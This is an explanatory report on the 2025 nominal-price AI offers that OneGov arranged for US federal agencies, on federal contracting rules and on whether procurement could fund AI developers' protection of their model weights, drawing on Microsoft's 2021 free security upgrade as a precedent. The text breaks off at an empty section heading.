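# One-Dollar Government AI Deals and Whether Procurement Funds AI Security

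## How government purchases could pay for an AI developer's security

In August and September 2025, the main American developers of AI models offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar or less. They made the offers through OneGov, a program that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, began in April 2025 to get one price and one set of terms for the whole government. In the same months, people worried about spies stealing AI models saw federal purchases as a way to improve the developers' security, and some hoped the government would share the cost. Whether a purchase can do that depends on the type of contract, the price, and whose security it is meant to improve.

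Much OneGov buying runs through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. An agency buying an ordinary commercial product must look there, or to another government-wide contract, before running its own procurement. This rule is in Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the new text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The contractor on a Schedule contract is often a reseller such as Carahsoft, which holds contracts for many software makers' products, takes the agency's order and pays the maker. The reseller may therefore keep some of the agency's money.

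### What a thief would take

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to develop it. According to *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, and a thief could rapidly adapt the weights. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) used a report by the firm Gladstone AI to show how exposed the companies were. One attack could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Another let hackers work out a small model's architecture from only the power consumption of its hardware.

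Protecting a model's weights well is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, defines five security levels, the fifth meant to defend against the most capable state attackers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at Level 2 or 3 and estimated that Level 5 could take five years of research and massive investment. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a design for the kind of facility the money would buy, purpose-built with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which are links that carry data in one direction only.

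A security subsidy is government money for protection that a developer would otherwise fund itself or go without. It does the most good where developers would otherwise spend too little, and elsewhere it mostly replaces their own money. Developers may not need the help, since they have strong reasons to guard such valuable property and many of them are rich. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, sets out that argument but gives reasons to doubt it. The harm from a stolen model would fall largely on the public, so a company weighing only its own losses will spend too little. A lab in a race may also think security would slow it down, particularly if it suspects that its rivals are skimping.

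### Whose security

"Security" can mean at least three things in a federal AI contract, so a contract can contain pages of security terms and still do nothing to protect the model weights.

Security measures protect three different things. The first is the customer's data, the prompts, documents and records that agency employees put into the model. Protecting it means encrypting it and keeping each customer's files separate. The second is the government's own systems, the networks and software to which an agency connects the model. An attacker could get in through an AI agent that can read email or run code, so the agency limits the agent's permissions and tests how it handles malicious inputs. The third is the developer's model weights. Protecting them means restricting which employees can access them, monitoring what leaves the data center, and securing the machines on which the developer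 trains and tests its models.

Some measures serve more than one of these purposes. RAND's design for a secure data center would protect both a model's weights and the data users send to it. But there are several copies of the weights, and a contract may cover only one. Federal agencies can use several leading models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues noted that this lets providers serve federal customers without applying the full set of controls to their internal development environments. A thief who finds the copy in the approved cloud too hard to steal can try to take one from the developer's own machines.

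The same difficulty affects SecureAI, a program Mitch and colleagues sketched partly to protect model weights from unauthorized access. It would open federal business only to developers that meet security standards, which would rise with the sensitivity of the government's data. Work with personnel or financial records would require RAND Levels 1 to 3, law enforcement or critical infrastructure data Level 4, and Secret or Top Secret material Level 5. A company could therefore sell its most powerful model for routine office work at the lowest tier, even though the weights would be just as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

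### Who has argued that purchasing funds security

Arnold comes close to saying outright that government purchases could pay for an AI developer's security. Arnold wanted the riskiest models to be kept in government-audited data centers with vetted staff and legally treated as state secrets. Security spending would then become "a strategic co-investment by the government," Arnold wrote, and would strengthen the leading labs "financially through federal partnerships." Arnold did not specify what kind of contract would provide the money.

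Defense contracting offers an older and blunter example of government purchases paying for security. In 2020 the Pentagon was introducing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to prove their cyber defenses before they can win certain work. Katie Arrington, an official who spoke for the scheme, told the consulting firm Pivot Point Security (2020): "Security is an allowable cost—if we value it, we pay for it."

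Other writers rely on the government's leverage as a customer. Under the SecureAI plan, developers with good security earn permission to sell. The lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) argued in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government can use procurement to impose on AI developers what a presidential order on AI describes as voluntary. Neither approach requires the government to pay for the security it demands.

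Requiring security is different from paying for it, though the two are easy to confuse because both end with a better-protected developer that has the government as a customer. A buyer can require security without contributing to its cost, or pay a high price without getting any security in return.

### Routes from a purchase to a security budget

**Profit on sales.** A developer that charges more than its serving cost, meaning the computing and support needed to provide the service, can spend the surplus on guards and encryption or on a bigger training run. Sales pay for added security only if the price exceeds the serving cost after any reseller takes a share, and if managers spend some of the surplus on security they would not have bought anyway. A one-dollar price leaves no surplus, but the Defense Department's AI contracts of July 2025, with ceilings of $200 million each, at least left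 room for one.

Even at an adequate price, a fixed-price contract can discourage spending on security, because the seller keeps whatever it saves. Fixed prices appeal to the government because they push contractors to control costs, but the seller can also save by spending less on protections that the buyer never sees.

**Overhead.** Some federal contracts have no fixed price. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government guarantees to repay the contractor's allowable costs and may pay a profit on top, according to President Trump's executive order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026). Arrington's remark makes sense for this type of contract.

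Under Part 31 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a contractor charges direct costs, such as the wages of engineers who work on only one project, to that project's contract. It groups indirect costs, which serve several projects, into pools and spreads each pool over all its work, including commercial work, roughly in proportion to the benefit each project receives. Under *Subpart 42.7* of the regulation, the resulting indirect cost rate determines how much overhead the government repays on its cost-reimbursement contracts.

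A company-wide security department fits this scheme well. A cost can count toward a government contract if it is necessary to the overall operation of the business, even if it can't be tied to that contract. It must also be reasonable and comply with the accounting rules and the contract's terms. Part 31 explicitly allows "plant protection costs," which include guards' wages and equipment, depreciation on protective installations, and the cost of meeting military requirements. A contractor's independent research is also allowable as an indirect cost, so in-house work on better ways to protect model weights might be included in the pool.

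Cybersecurity has no such explicit entry, and the official position on it is permissive but vague. In a Defense Department rulemaking exchange reproduced by CyberSheath, a security contractor, companies asked the department to fund the cost of new cybersecurity rules. The department offered no separate funding. It replied that its cost principles would not make compliance costs unallowable if they passed the ordinary tests, and that contractors would account for them "through the normal course of business." *CMMC and the Three Cs*, by the law firm Akin Gump, warned that officials' statements about allowable certification costs were too broad for contractors to rely on.

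Overhead payments can fund security only if the developer holds cost-reimbursement contracts, keeps records that support every claimed cost, and satisfies the contracting officer that the security spending qualifies. Their advantage over profit is that the government reimburses actual spending, which can include spending to secure the model weights because the overhead pool covers the whole company. However, the government pays only in proportion to its share of the company's work, which may be tiny for a firm with hundreds of millions of private users.

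The 2026 executive order has made it harder for agencies to use contracts without a fixed price. Contracting officers must now justify each one in writing to the head of the agency, who must also approve those above $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. The approval rule exempts research and development, the work for which an AI developer would be most likely to get such a contract.

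The government can also buy the protection itself, under its own contract or as a separately priced item in a larger one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program along these lines, with work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The money is then designated for security, and the government can ask to see what it paid for. The agency needs funds that it may lawfully spend on a private company's defenses, and the contract's wording has to cover the places where the developer keeps its weights. A contract to harden a government cloud would not secure the developer's training machines.

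The government could also provide such help as services instead of cash. Mitch and colleagues pointed out that government teams already test defense contractors' networks for free by attacking them as an adversary would, and suggested giving AI labs more access to these tests and to government vetting of personnel. Both would save a developer money or give it something it could not buy, even if the government bought no AI from it.

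A purchasing agency can make security a condition of sale by refusing to buy from a developer that lacks certain protections. Under SecureAI, a developer would submit a security plan, undergo testing by an accredited outside assessor, and obtain an authorization. To keep the authorization, it would have to accept continuous monitoring, and the government could suspend or revoke the authorization if the developer failed to maintain its defenses.

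When the government makes security a condition of purchase, the developer pays for it, with no security funding from the government. Mitch and colleagues wrote that this works only where companies value participation enough to absorb the extra expense, and that a company that does not depend on government contracts may leave. Because developers can leave, they added, the government cannot set very strict requirements without losing access to the models it wants. A condition therefore works best on a developer that earns a lot from federal sales or badly wants to. To help prevent theft, it must also apply to the developer's own systems, and someone has to check that the developer complies.

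A developer may accept a loss today because it expects profitable federal business later. It might build a secure facility before any agency has ordered one, or offer a loss leader, a product sold below cost to win later sales. In either case, investors or other customers cover the cost in the meantime. The hope of future orders leads to better protection only if the developer believes that agencies will choose suppliers partly for their security. If it expects agencies to choose the tool their staff already know, discounts are a more sensible investment than security.

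Federal rules also limit how a seller may recoup its losses. Under the FAR's *3.501-1 Definition*, "buying-in" means offering a price below expected cost in the hope of raising the contract amount after award or winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. The companion rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *3.501 Buying-in*, requires contracting officers to stop contractors from recovering such losses. Part 31 also bars a contractor from charging losses on one contract to another. These rules seem to leave room for a cheap introductory offer followed by sales at an ordinary market price, since an ordinary price is not artificially high. The seller would then have to recoup its loss from the profit on the later sales, which is no more earmarked for security than any other profit.

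### Why an AI subscription closes the overhead route

An agency that subscribes to a chatbot is buying a commercial product, like a word processor. Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies must use fixed prices for commercial products and services as far as practicable, and they may not use cost-reimbursement contracts. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, contains the same ban. The only other option, for some commercial services, is to pay by the hour with a ceiling on the total.

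Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* defines a firm fixed price as one that does not change with the contractor's experience in performing the work. If a developer doubles its security staff halfway through the year, the agency owes the same amount. Under consumption-based pricing, the agency pays for each million tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads or writes. The total bill rises with use, but the rate still does not change with the developer's costs.

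The buyer also learns little about those costs. The government's Cost Accounting Standards generally do not apply to commercial purchases. A contracting officer judges whether the price is fair mainly by comparing competing offers, and does not need to ask what the developer spends on guards or encryption. Even when officials analyze the costs behind a fixed price, under Part 31 the parties agree only on the total, so there is no separate amount for security that the government could later enforce or audit.

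The subscription leaves the developer a profit margin that it can spend on anything. An agency can write security conditions into the contract or buy security separately, but buying the product does not by itself do either.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are invented, and serve only to compare the routes. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on security, all of it allowable, and cost-reimbursement contracts carry 5% of the cost base over which it spreads its overhead. The government's share is:

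0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

The government also contributes to additional security spending. If the developer spends another $1 million on security, the government repays $50,000, so the developer's own cost is $950,000. The discount is small, but the developer does not get it on spending outside the overhead pools.

Now suppose the developer sells $20 million of subscriptions at a fixed price, and supplying them costs $10 million. The $10 million margin is twice the sum from overhead, and the developer may spend it on anything. An extra $1 million of security still costs it the full $1 million. Its managers decide how much of the margin goes to protecting the weights. If they divide it like the rest of their budget, and security takes 2% of that budget, the sale adds $200,000 to security. To match the $5 million from overhead at those rates, the developer would have to sell the government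 $500 million of subscriptions.

Finally, if the developer supplies the same subscriptions for $1, it has no margin to divide and still has to pay the $10 million serving cost. Unless some later sale makes up for the cost, that money has to come from the same funds that pay for the developer's security.

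## Microsoft's free security upgrade for federal agencies, 2021 to 2024

Four years before the one-dollar AI offers, Microsoft gave federal agencies its advanced security software free for up to a year and sent consultants to install it at no charge. People inside the company called this the White House Offer. It is the closest precedent for the AI deals, though the free product was itself security software. Much of the public account comes from a ProPublica investigation published in November 2024.

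### The attacks of 2020 and 2021

In late 2020 the government learned of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from agencies including the National Nuclear Security Administration. The attack hit nine agencies and 100 private companies, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2021). Soon after, other attackers, some with ties to the Chinese government, broke into tens of thousands of servers running Exchange, Microsoft's email software.

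Officials investigating these attacks often lacked the records they needed, because Microsoft kept the best ones for customers with its most expensive license, G5. Many federal employees had a lower tier called G3. Microsoft explained the difference in its written answers to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Questions for Brad Smith, President and Chief Legal Officer, Microsoft Corporation* (2021). G3 logged more than 400 kinds of event and kept the records for 90 days. G5 kept the main records for a year and also logged when users accessed mail and when they sent it. An agency without G5 could therefore have trouble finding out which messages a spy had read.

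At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Smith whether Microsoft made a profit on this extra logging. Smith replied that everything the company did, apart from philanthropy, was "designed to generate a return."

In March 2021, according to Reuters, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drafted a plan to spend more than $150 million of its Covid relief money on a "secure cloud platform." People briefed on the plan said the money was for Microsoft, largely to upgrade other agencies' existing licenses. Senator Ron Wyden objected that the government should not use even bigger contracts to reward a company that had sold it insecure software.

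In April, Microsoft's *Addressing Audit Log Storage for U.S. Federal Government Customers* offered federal customers a free year of the better logging. Fewer agencies took the offer than the company had hoped. Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that this was a "lesson learned." Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said the reason was that new software is a pain to install, even when it's free.

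### What Microsoft offered

That spring Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, asked Smith for an initiative that President Biden could announce at a cybersecurity summit in August. The administration wanted Microsoft to include its advanced security tools in the licenses agencies already had. A Microsoft executive told ProPublica that giving the tools away permanently was out of the question, so the company offered them for a limited time.

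Microsoft publicly pledged $150 million in technical services to help federal, state and local governments upgrade their security, according to the White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021). Microsoft later specified that $50 million of this would help federal agencies replace old infrastructure with cloud services. In a separate commitment covering all its customers, the company promised to spend $20 billion over five years on building security into its products and selling advanced security tools. Microsoft was to bear the cost of both commitments.

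Along with the consultants, Microsoft offered agencies with G3 licenses the G5 security features free for up to a year. ProPublica reported in a follow-up article in April 2025 that Microsoft supplied the consultants under written agreements that waived payment in advance, but treated the software as a "100% discount" on existing contracts. Several procurement lawyers doubted that this was proper, and similar doubts arose over the AI deals.

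### From free trial to paid subscription

The consultants worked inside the agencies. Under one proposal ProPublica reviewed, they would have government desks, phones and access to federal networks. They switched on the new features, connected them to the agencies' systems and trained the staff. Former salespeople said this was meant to make the upgrade "sticky," since agency employees would be using the tools every day by the end of the year.

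Meanwhile, Microsoft's salespeople told agencies they could save money by dropping other companies' security products, which they said G5 made redundant. Employees called this the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi said an upgrade could typically displace half a dozen vendors or more. The advice was reasonable in that it avoided paying twice for the same function, but an agency that followed it no longer had its old tools to fall back on when the free year ended.

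At renewal, an agency could either start paying for G5 or give it up. Going back to G3 meant losing protections it had come to rely on, unless it bought replacements. To do that, it would have to find money, choose vendors, install their products across its systems and retrain its staff again, all without leaving a gap in its defenses. ProPublica's sources called this cumbersome and costly but gave no figure. The Defense Department's IT agency used the same reasoning in 2024 to justify placing a $5.2 million order for new services directly with Microsoft. It wrote that changing supplier would mean "additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts."

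Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that had accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded in the same period, according to Sondhi. G5's retail price was nearly 60% above G3's, but agencies negotiate discounts, and some saved money by canceling other products, so their total spending on software may have risen by less.

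Microsoft hoped to sell more than the security license. The upgrades encouraged agencies to use other products that ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which charges for storage and computing power by use. Salespeople expected the offer to "spin the meter" and take business from Amazon.

The Defense Department had not finished converting by 2023, however. Axios' *Pentagon weighs Microsoft licensing upgrades* (2024) described a draft memo that would require every part of the department to start moving to E5, the Pentagon's name for the top tier, by June 2024 and finish a year later. Senators Eric Schmitt and Ron Wyden (2024) wrote to the department to object. They argued that security should be a core part of software, not an extra that companies "upsell," and that relying on one supplier would let a single flaw do more damage.

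By June 2025 the department had more than 2 million E5 licenses, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO reviewing Microsoft 365 licenses as part of DOGE-related cuts*. Katie Arrington, who had earlier called security an allowable cost for contractors and was by then the acting chief information officer, said that not everyone in the department needed one. The lock-in therefore had limits, because the department could still consider giving some employees a cheaper license, even if replacing Microsoft altogether was hardly practical.

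The sums involved suggest that Microsoft recovered its outlay quickly. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the top tier brought in an extra $100 per user per year:

2 million × $100 = $200 million a year

That amount, from one department in one year, is more than the $150 million pledge. Not all of those licenses came from the offer, and Microsoft had other costs, including the free software. But it had failed for years to sell these agencies the upgrade, so it lost few sales by giving it away for a year.

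### How good the evidence is

ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer, most of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers. Sondhi gave his name, but he now works for Trellix, a security company that lost federal business after the offer, so he has a stake in the story. ProPublica cited few documents from the campaign itself. Besides the consulting proposal, it cited a June 2022 email in which a Microsoft representative offered the Department of Veterans Affairs free installation help, "working in conjunction with the White House."

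These documents support the account of how the consultants worked and how Microsoft used the White House's name, but they do not establish that the company planned from the start to trap its customers. ProPublica based that claim on the accounts of former employees, which agree with one another. Three of them said that Wes Anderson, a Microsoft vice president, asked for forecasts of which Defense Department customers would pay for G5 once the offer ended. Microsoft replied that forecasting is routine, which is true, but such forecasts also mean that the company expected some of the free users to pay.

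Microsoft's revenue from the offer is the least certain part of this account. ProPublica wrote that the offer opened the way to billions of dollars in sales, but published no financial accounts showing how much came from it. Later contracts don't show the amount either. The Pentagon's $9.7 billion agreement of May 2026 covers Windows, Office and cloud services for five years, and officials said it replaced existing contracts and involved no new funding.

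### Microsoft's defense

Faehl told ProPublica that Microsoft's "sole goal" was to answer an urgent request from the administration to protect agencies under attack. The company argued that agencies should not have to wait for a procurement to be secure, and that nothing obliged them to buy the upgrade afterwards. It added that the offer had cost it a lot, with no guarantee of renewals.

Much of this is right. The White House did ask for help, and agencies got protections they had put off for years, largely because of the price. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, defended the purchase by saying the product worked, and a spokesperson said the department had tested several vendors' products.

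The best evidence that the upgrade was worth having comes from a 2023 attack in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials. The State Department noticed first. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the department had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, using the log of mailbox access that came with G5. The department warned Microsoft, which then found 21 more affected organizations. CISA and the FBI wrote in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. The State Department had bought its G5 license, and the Board did not mention whether it had a free one first, so the episode is evidence for the product more than for the free offer.

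Microsoft's defense is weakest on the time limit, because an urgent request explains why the company gave agencies the tools at once but not why it would charge for them a year later, even though the administration had wanted them included in existing licenses. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel with members from industry, recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge. According to Schmitt and Wyden's letter, Microsoft promised its customers better logs for free after the 2023 attack.

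Microsoft also had to correct part of its defense. Faehl first said the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust problems. After Tim Wu, the adviser Smith had called, denied approving anything, the company described the call as informal. Microsoft quite possibly wanted both to help and to sell more licenses. The agencies had the same reasons for accepting whichever motive was stronger.

### Whose security improved

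The offer protected the government's email accounts, devices and networks, but it did not pay to defend Microsoft's own systems. The 2023 attack illustrates the difference.

The hackers got in with a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Services identify users by digital tokens signed with such a key, so anyone who has the key can forge the tokens. Because of a second flaw in Microsoft's systems, this key let the hackers into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. An agency with G5 could detect someone using the stolen key on its mailboxes but could not protect the key itself.

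A customer would be even less likely to notice the theft of an AI developer's model weights than the theft of its own email. The email hackers had to enter customers' accounts and left traces there, but someone could copy model weights from a developer's servers without touching an agency's account.

Microsoft's experience also gives some reason to doubt that suppliers will spend profits from government sales on their own defenses. In early 2021 the company was already earning $10 billion a year from security products, yet the Board concluded that its corporate culture had "deprioritized" investment in its own security. The subscriptions that followed the White House Offer began too late to have prevented most of the failures the Board described, so those failures are not a fair test of how that revenue affected Microsoft's security. But its earlier security sales had evidently not led it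 to invest enough in protecting itself.

### What the AI deals have in common with it

In 2026, ProPublica compared Microsoft's free upgrade with the one-dollar AI deals and warned agencies that the cheap AI tools might become expensive later. In each case, a supplier offered its product free or nearly free for a limited time, with the administration's encouragement, and hoped agencies would pay afterwards. Both also involve charges that rise with use, as Azure's do.

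Microsoft's free security upgrade is directly connected to one of its later AI offers. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies with G5 licenses, the expensive licenses Microsoft had spread through the upgrade, could have its AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to 12 months. Only agencies that joined by September 30, 2026 could get the discounts for the second and third years, according to Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*.

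Unlike the White House Offer, the other AI deals gave agencies chatbots, which help employees write, search and program but do not defend the agency's network. An agency that declined the one-dollar price was therefore not leaving itself open to attack. Several developers also made offers within weeks of one another, and an agency could try more than one for a few dollars, whereas Microsoft had used its free year to push competitors out.

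Chatbots are also easier to replace. A user can type the same question into another one with little retraining, and the switch leaves no gap in the agency's defenses. Switching becomes harder once an agency has connected a model to its records, built its own software around it or written hundreds of instructions tailored to it. To guard against this, federal guidance calls for agencies to write data and model portability into their AI contracts, as Christopher Steven Marcum, who helped draft it, noted in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026). Copilot is harder to give up than most chatbots because it works inside the Microsoft programs that agencies already use.

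## The one-dollar offers of August and September 2025

The one-dollar AI deals grew out of OneGov, a discount program for office software. When GSA launched the program on April 29, it had already negotiated better terms with Microsoft and a temporary 71% cut in the price of Google Workspace, Google's email and document suite (GSA, 2025). Agencies had long bargained separately for the same software and often paid different prices for it. GSA also planned to deal directly with software makers, whereas agencies had usually bought through resellers.

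Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) reported that GSA had no strategy document when it launched OneGov and was still writing one. MeriTalk reported that by early August GSA had arranged discounts with Oracle, Elastic, Google, Adobe, Salesforce and Docusign. Those companies took a percentage off their usual prices. The AI developers instead charged a nominal price, a token payment unrelated to what the product costs or usually sells for.

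### The offers in order

On August 5, GSA announced that it had added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the Multiple Award Schedule. The next day, OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organizations, for $1. In GSA's announcement of the offer, Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, encouraged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI's lead.

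Anthropic matched the price six days later and opened its offer to Congress and the courts as well as civilian agencies (GSA 2025). Google followed on August 21 with an offer at 47 cents, and Microsoft on September 2 with its free year of Copilot. On September 25, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered its Grok models at 42 cents for 18 months. GSA (2025) called the xAI deal's price the lowest and its term the longest to date.

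Perplexity's offer is often grouped with these, but GSA (2025) announced it later, on November 19, at 25 cents for 18 months. Perplexity sells a search and drafting tool that runs on several developers' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* observed that prices seemed to fall as companies undercut one another. A difference of a few cents can't have mattered to any agency's budget, so the undercutting was probably for publicity.

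Meta also reached a OneGov agreement that year, according to GovCIO's *GSA’s OneGov Strategy Simplifies AI Buying for Agencies*. Anyone could already download the weights of Meta's Llama models for free, so Meta had no price to cut or secret weights to protect for those models.

| Product | Announced in 2025 | Price | Eligible buyers | Original end date | Limits | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
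| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | August 6 | $1 per agency | Federal agencies | September 30, 2026 | Advanced features for 60 days, then by paid credits | Introductory training, user community |
| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | August 12 | $1 per agency | Civilian agencies, Congress, the courts | August 10, 2026 | Haiku and Sonnet models only | Technical support |
| Google: Gemini for Government | August 21 | $0.47 per agency | Federal agencies | September 30, 2026 | 1,000 users as standard, more at no charge | Enterprise search, NotebookLM, ready-made AI agents |
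| Microsoft: Copilot | September 2 | Free for up to 12 months | Agencies with G5 licenses | Agencies had to join by September 30, 2026 | No Secret or Top Secret clouds | Workshops, $20 million in support services |
| xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | September 25 | $0.42 per agency | Federal agencies | March 2027 | Higher usage limits only with an upgrade | Dedicated engineers, training |
| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | November 19 | $0.25 per agency | Federal agencies | 18-month term | None announced | Optional connections to agency files and email |

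### What a dollar bought

GSA and the companies sometimes described the same offer differently. The purchase guides from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled most of these deals, resolve most of the differences because they set out the terms on which agencies could order.

GSA announced a price of $1 per agency for ChatGPT but listed it at "$1 per User" in its online catalog, *OneGov IT*. An agency buying it for 50,000 employees would pay $50,000 at the catalog price instead of $1. The per-agency price is right. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) also gave the price as $1 per agency, and Carahsoft's guide to the offer ruled out a "true-up," a later bill for users added during the year. The purchase guide for Claude, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, also set a price per organization.

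The announcements were also imprecise about how long access would last. OpenAI and GSA both promised ChatGPT for a year, but under Carahsoft's terms every agency's contract ended on September 30, 2026, regardless of when it started. An agency that joined on the first day, August 14, 2025, got more than 13 months, while one that joined the following June got less than four. Anthropic's offer also had a single end date, with access ending after August 10, 2026, which is why GSA had promised "up to" a full year.

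Google's offer had the most confusing dates. GSA called it "valid through 2026." In *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’*, Karen Dahut (2025), the head of Google's public sector business, gave a price of less than 50 cents per agency "for a year." Two weeks later, Khalsa (2025), writing for Carahsoft in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, gave an end date of September 30, 2026.

Khalsa's date is the one to use for the 47-cent price. It matches the reseller's purchase guide, and FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), published that August, described the Gemini deal as expiring the following month. The later date may belong to the wider package, because GSA's catalog gives December 31, 2026, for an entry that also includes discounts on Google's cloud services. (GSA has since extended the 47-cent price to February 2027, according to GSA's *Buy SI*, its current price table, in which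 "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.)

September 30 is also the last day of the federal fiscal year. An agency that wanted to keep ChatGPT or Gemini at a normal price would therefore have to pay for it from the next year's budget, which it would have started drafting before it knew how much its staff would use the tool.

Agencies did not always get the developer's best product at the nominal price. GSA wrote that they would get Anthropic's frontier models, with updates as new capabilities appeared. But Carahsoft's guide limited agencies to Haiku and Sonnet, the two smaller of Anthropic's three model lines, and left out Opus, the largest and most expensive to run.

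OpenAI limited its most expensive features by time. Carahsoft's terms provided "unlimited" use of advanced models for the first 60 days, with "unlimited" defined as 100 million credits. GSA described this as "an additional 60 day period," which sounds like two extra months at the end of the year. Agencies that wanted more of features such as Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, could buy more credits in packs.

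The Gemini offer started with a standard allotment of 1,000 users, and an agency could add more at no cost during the promotional period. After that, according to Carahsoft, customers "must renew at a per user price." An agency that had given Gemini to 20,000 employees for 47 cents would then have to pay for each one it wanted to keep on the service. The guide did not give the price.

Microsoft was more open about prices after the first year. Carahsoft listed a 50% discount on Copilot for the second year and 25% for the third, so agencies could at least estimate their bills.

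Several companies also offered staff time. xAI promised dedicated engineers, and Anthropic promised technical support for agencies adopting Claude. Microsoft committed $20 million in support services to help agencies use its offers (*Accelerating AI adoption for the US government*, 2025).

OpenAI included introductory courses and a user community in its $1 offer but sold more intensive help separately. One paid package included a dedicated manager and 24-hour support. Another, from the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, lasted from five weeks to a year. OpenAI could therefore earn some money from agencies during the year of the $1 offer, though from credits and support rather than the basic subscription.

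### How an announcement became an order

GSA changed a price in a catalog, and each agency then decided whether to order. GSA bought nothing by making the announcements, though they sound like purchases for the whole government.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described how the Claude offer was made in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a decision dismissing a competitor's complaint about the price. Carahsoft already had a contract under the Multiple Award Schedule, through which it sold the products of more than 300 companies. In July 2025 GSA added Claude to that contract. It then modified the contract again, revising the price list so that agencies could have Claude for $1 for one year. Anthropic supplied the product, but the contract was still between GSA and Carahsoft.

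An executive agency that wanted Claude then placed its own order with Carahsoft. Congress and the courts had to use their own contracts to get the same terms. For ChatGPT, Carahsoft set up a special product code so that agencies could order the $1 version from the schedule as they would any other software. An executive at a reseller told FedScoop that agencies had read so many press releases about OneGov that they didn't realize the transaction was "like any other line item" on the schedule.

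GSA stated in its catalog that OneGov purchases were not exempt from the usual ordering rules, so agencies still had to obtain quotes, document their choice and follow their own approval policies. GSA did not handle daily software support. Lawrence Hale, a senior official in its technology purchasing office, told FedScoop that agencies would deal with the manufacturers and their partners for that.

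Using a reseller was awkward for a program meant to bring the government and manufacturers into direct contact. Hale said it "takes time" to get a big manufacturer its own place on the schedule. Perplexity was the first AI company to sell through OneGov under its own contract. The Department of Health and Human Services, the first agency to accept OpenAI's $1 offer, bought through Carahsoft, though OpenAI trained the department's staff itself.

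Changing a price list commits no agency to buy anything and sets no federal money aside. Agencies paid only when they placed an order, and an order for the basic product was worth at most a dollar, before the reseller took any share.

### Why GSA and the companies said they did it

GSA tied every offer to America's AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 program to keep the United States ahead in AI. The plan called for faster adoption of AI across the government, and a price near zero removed one obstacle. Gruenbaum also welcomed Google's offer for giving agencies more options, which makes sense as a way to avoid depending on one supplier.

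GSA later put more emphasis on the deals' role as trials. In early 2026 Hale told FedScoop that the agency had deliberately made the deals temporary to lower the barrier to entry, and that they let agencies explore new tools at low risk. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, similarly said in Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026) that OneGov had given a way to buy AI to agencies that may have had only "early, light contact" with it.

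The terms partly support this account. The deals had end dates, and OpenAI's did not renew automatically, so an agency that did nothing would lose access without receiving a bill. But a cautious trial usually starts with a small group, and OpenAI and GSA wanted ChatGPT available to entire agencies. The August 2025 announcements also focused much more on rapid adoption than on testing.

The companies talked mainly about public service and national advantage. OpenAI wrote that it wanted government workers to spend less time on paperwork, and cited a Pennsylvania pilot in which state employees using ChatGPT saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the offer would help the federal workforce "maintain our competitive advantage." Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's public sector head, said the government should not have to choose between capability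 and affordability. Dahut presented Google as a long-term partner whose offer would help agencies "future-proof their AI investments." Of these statements, his comes closest to admitting an interest in later sales.

### What observers thought they wanted

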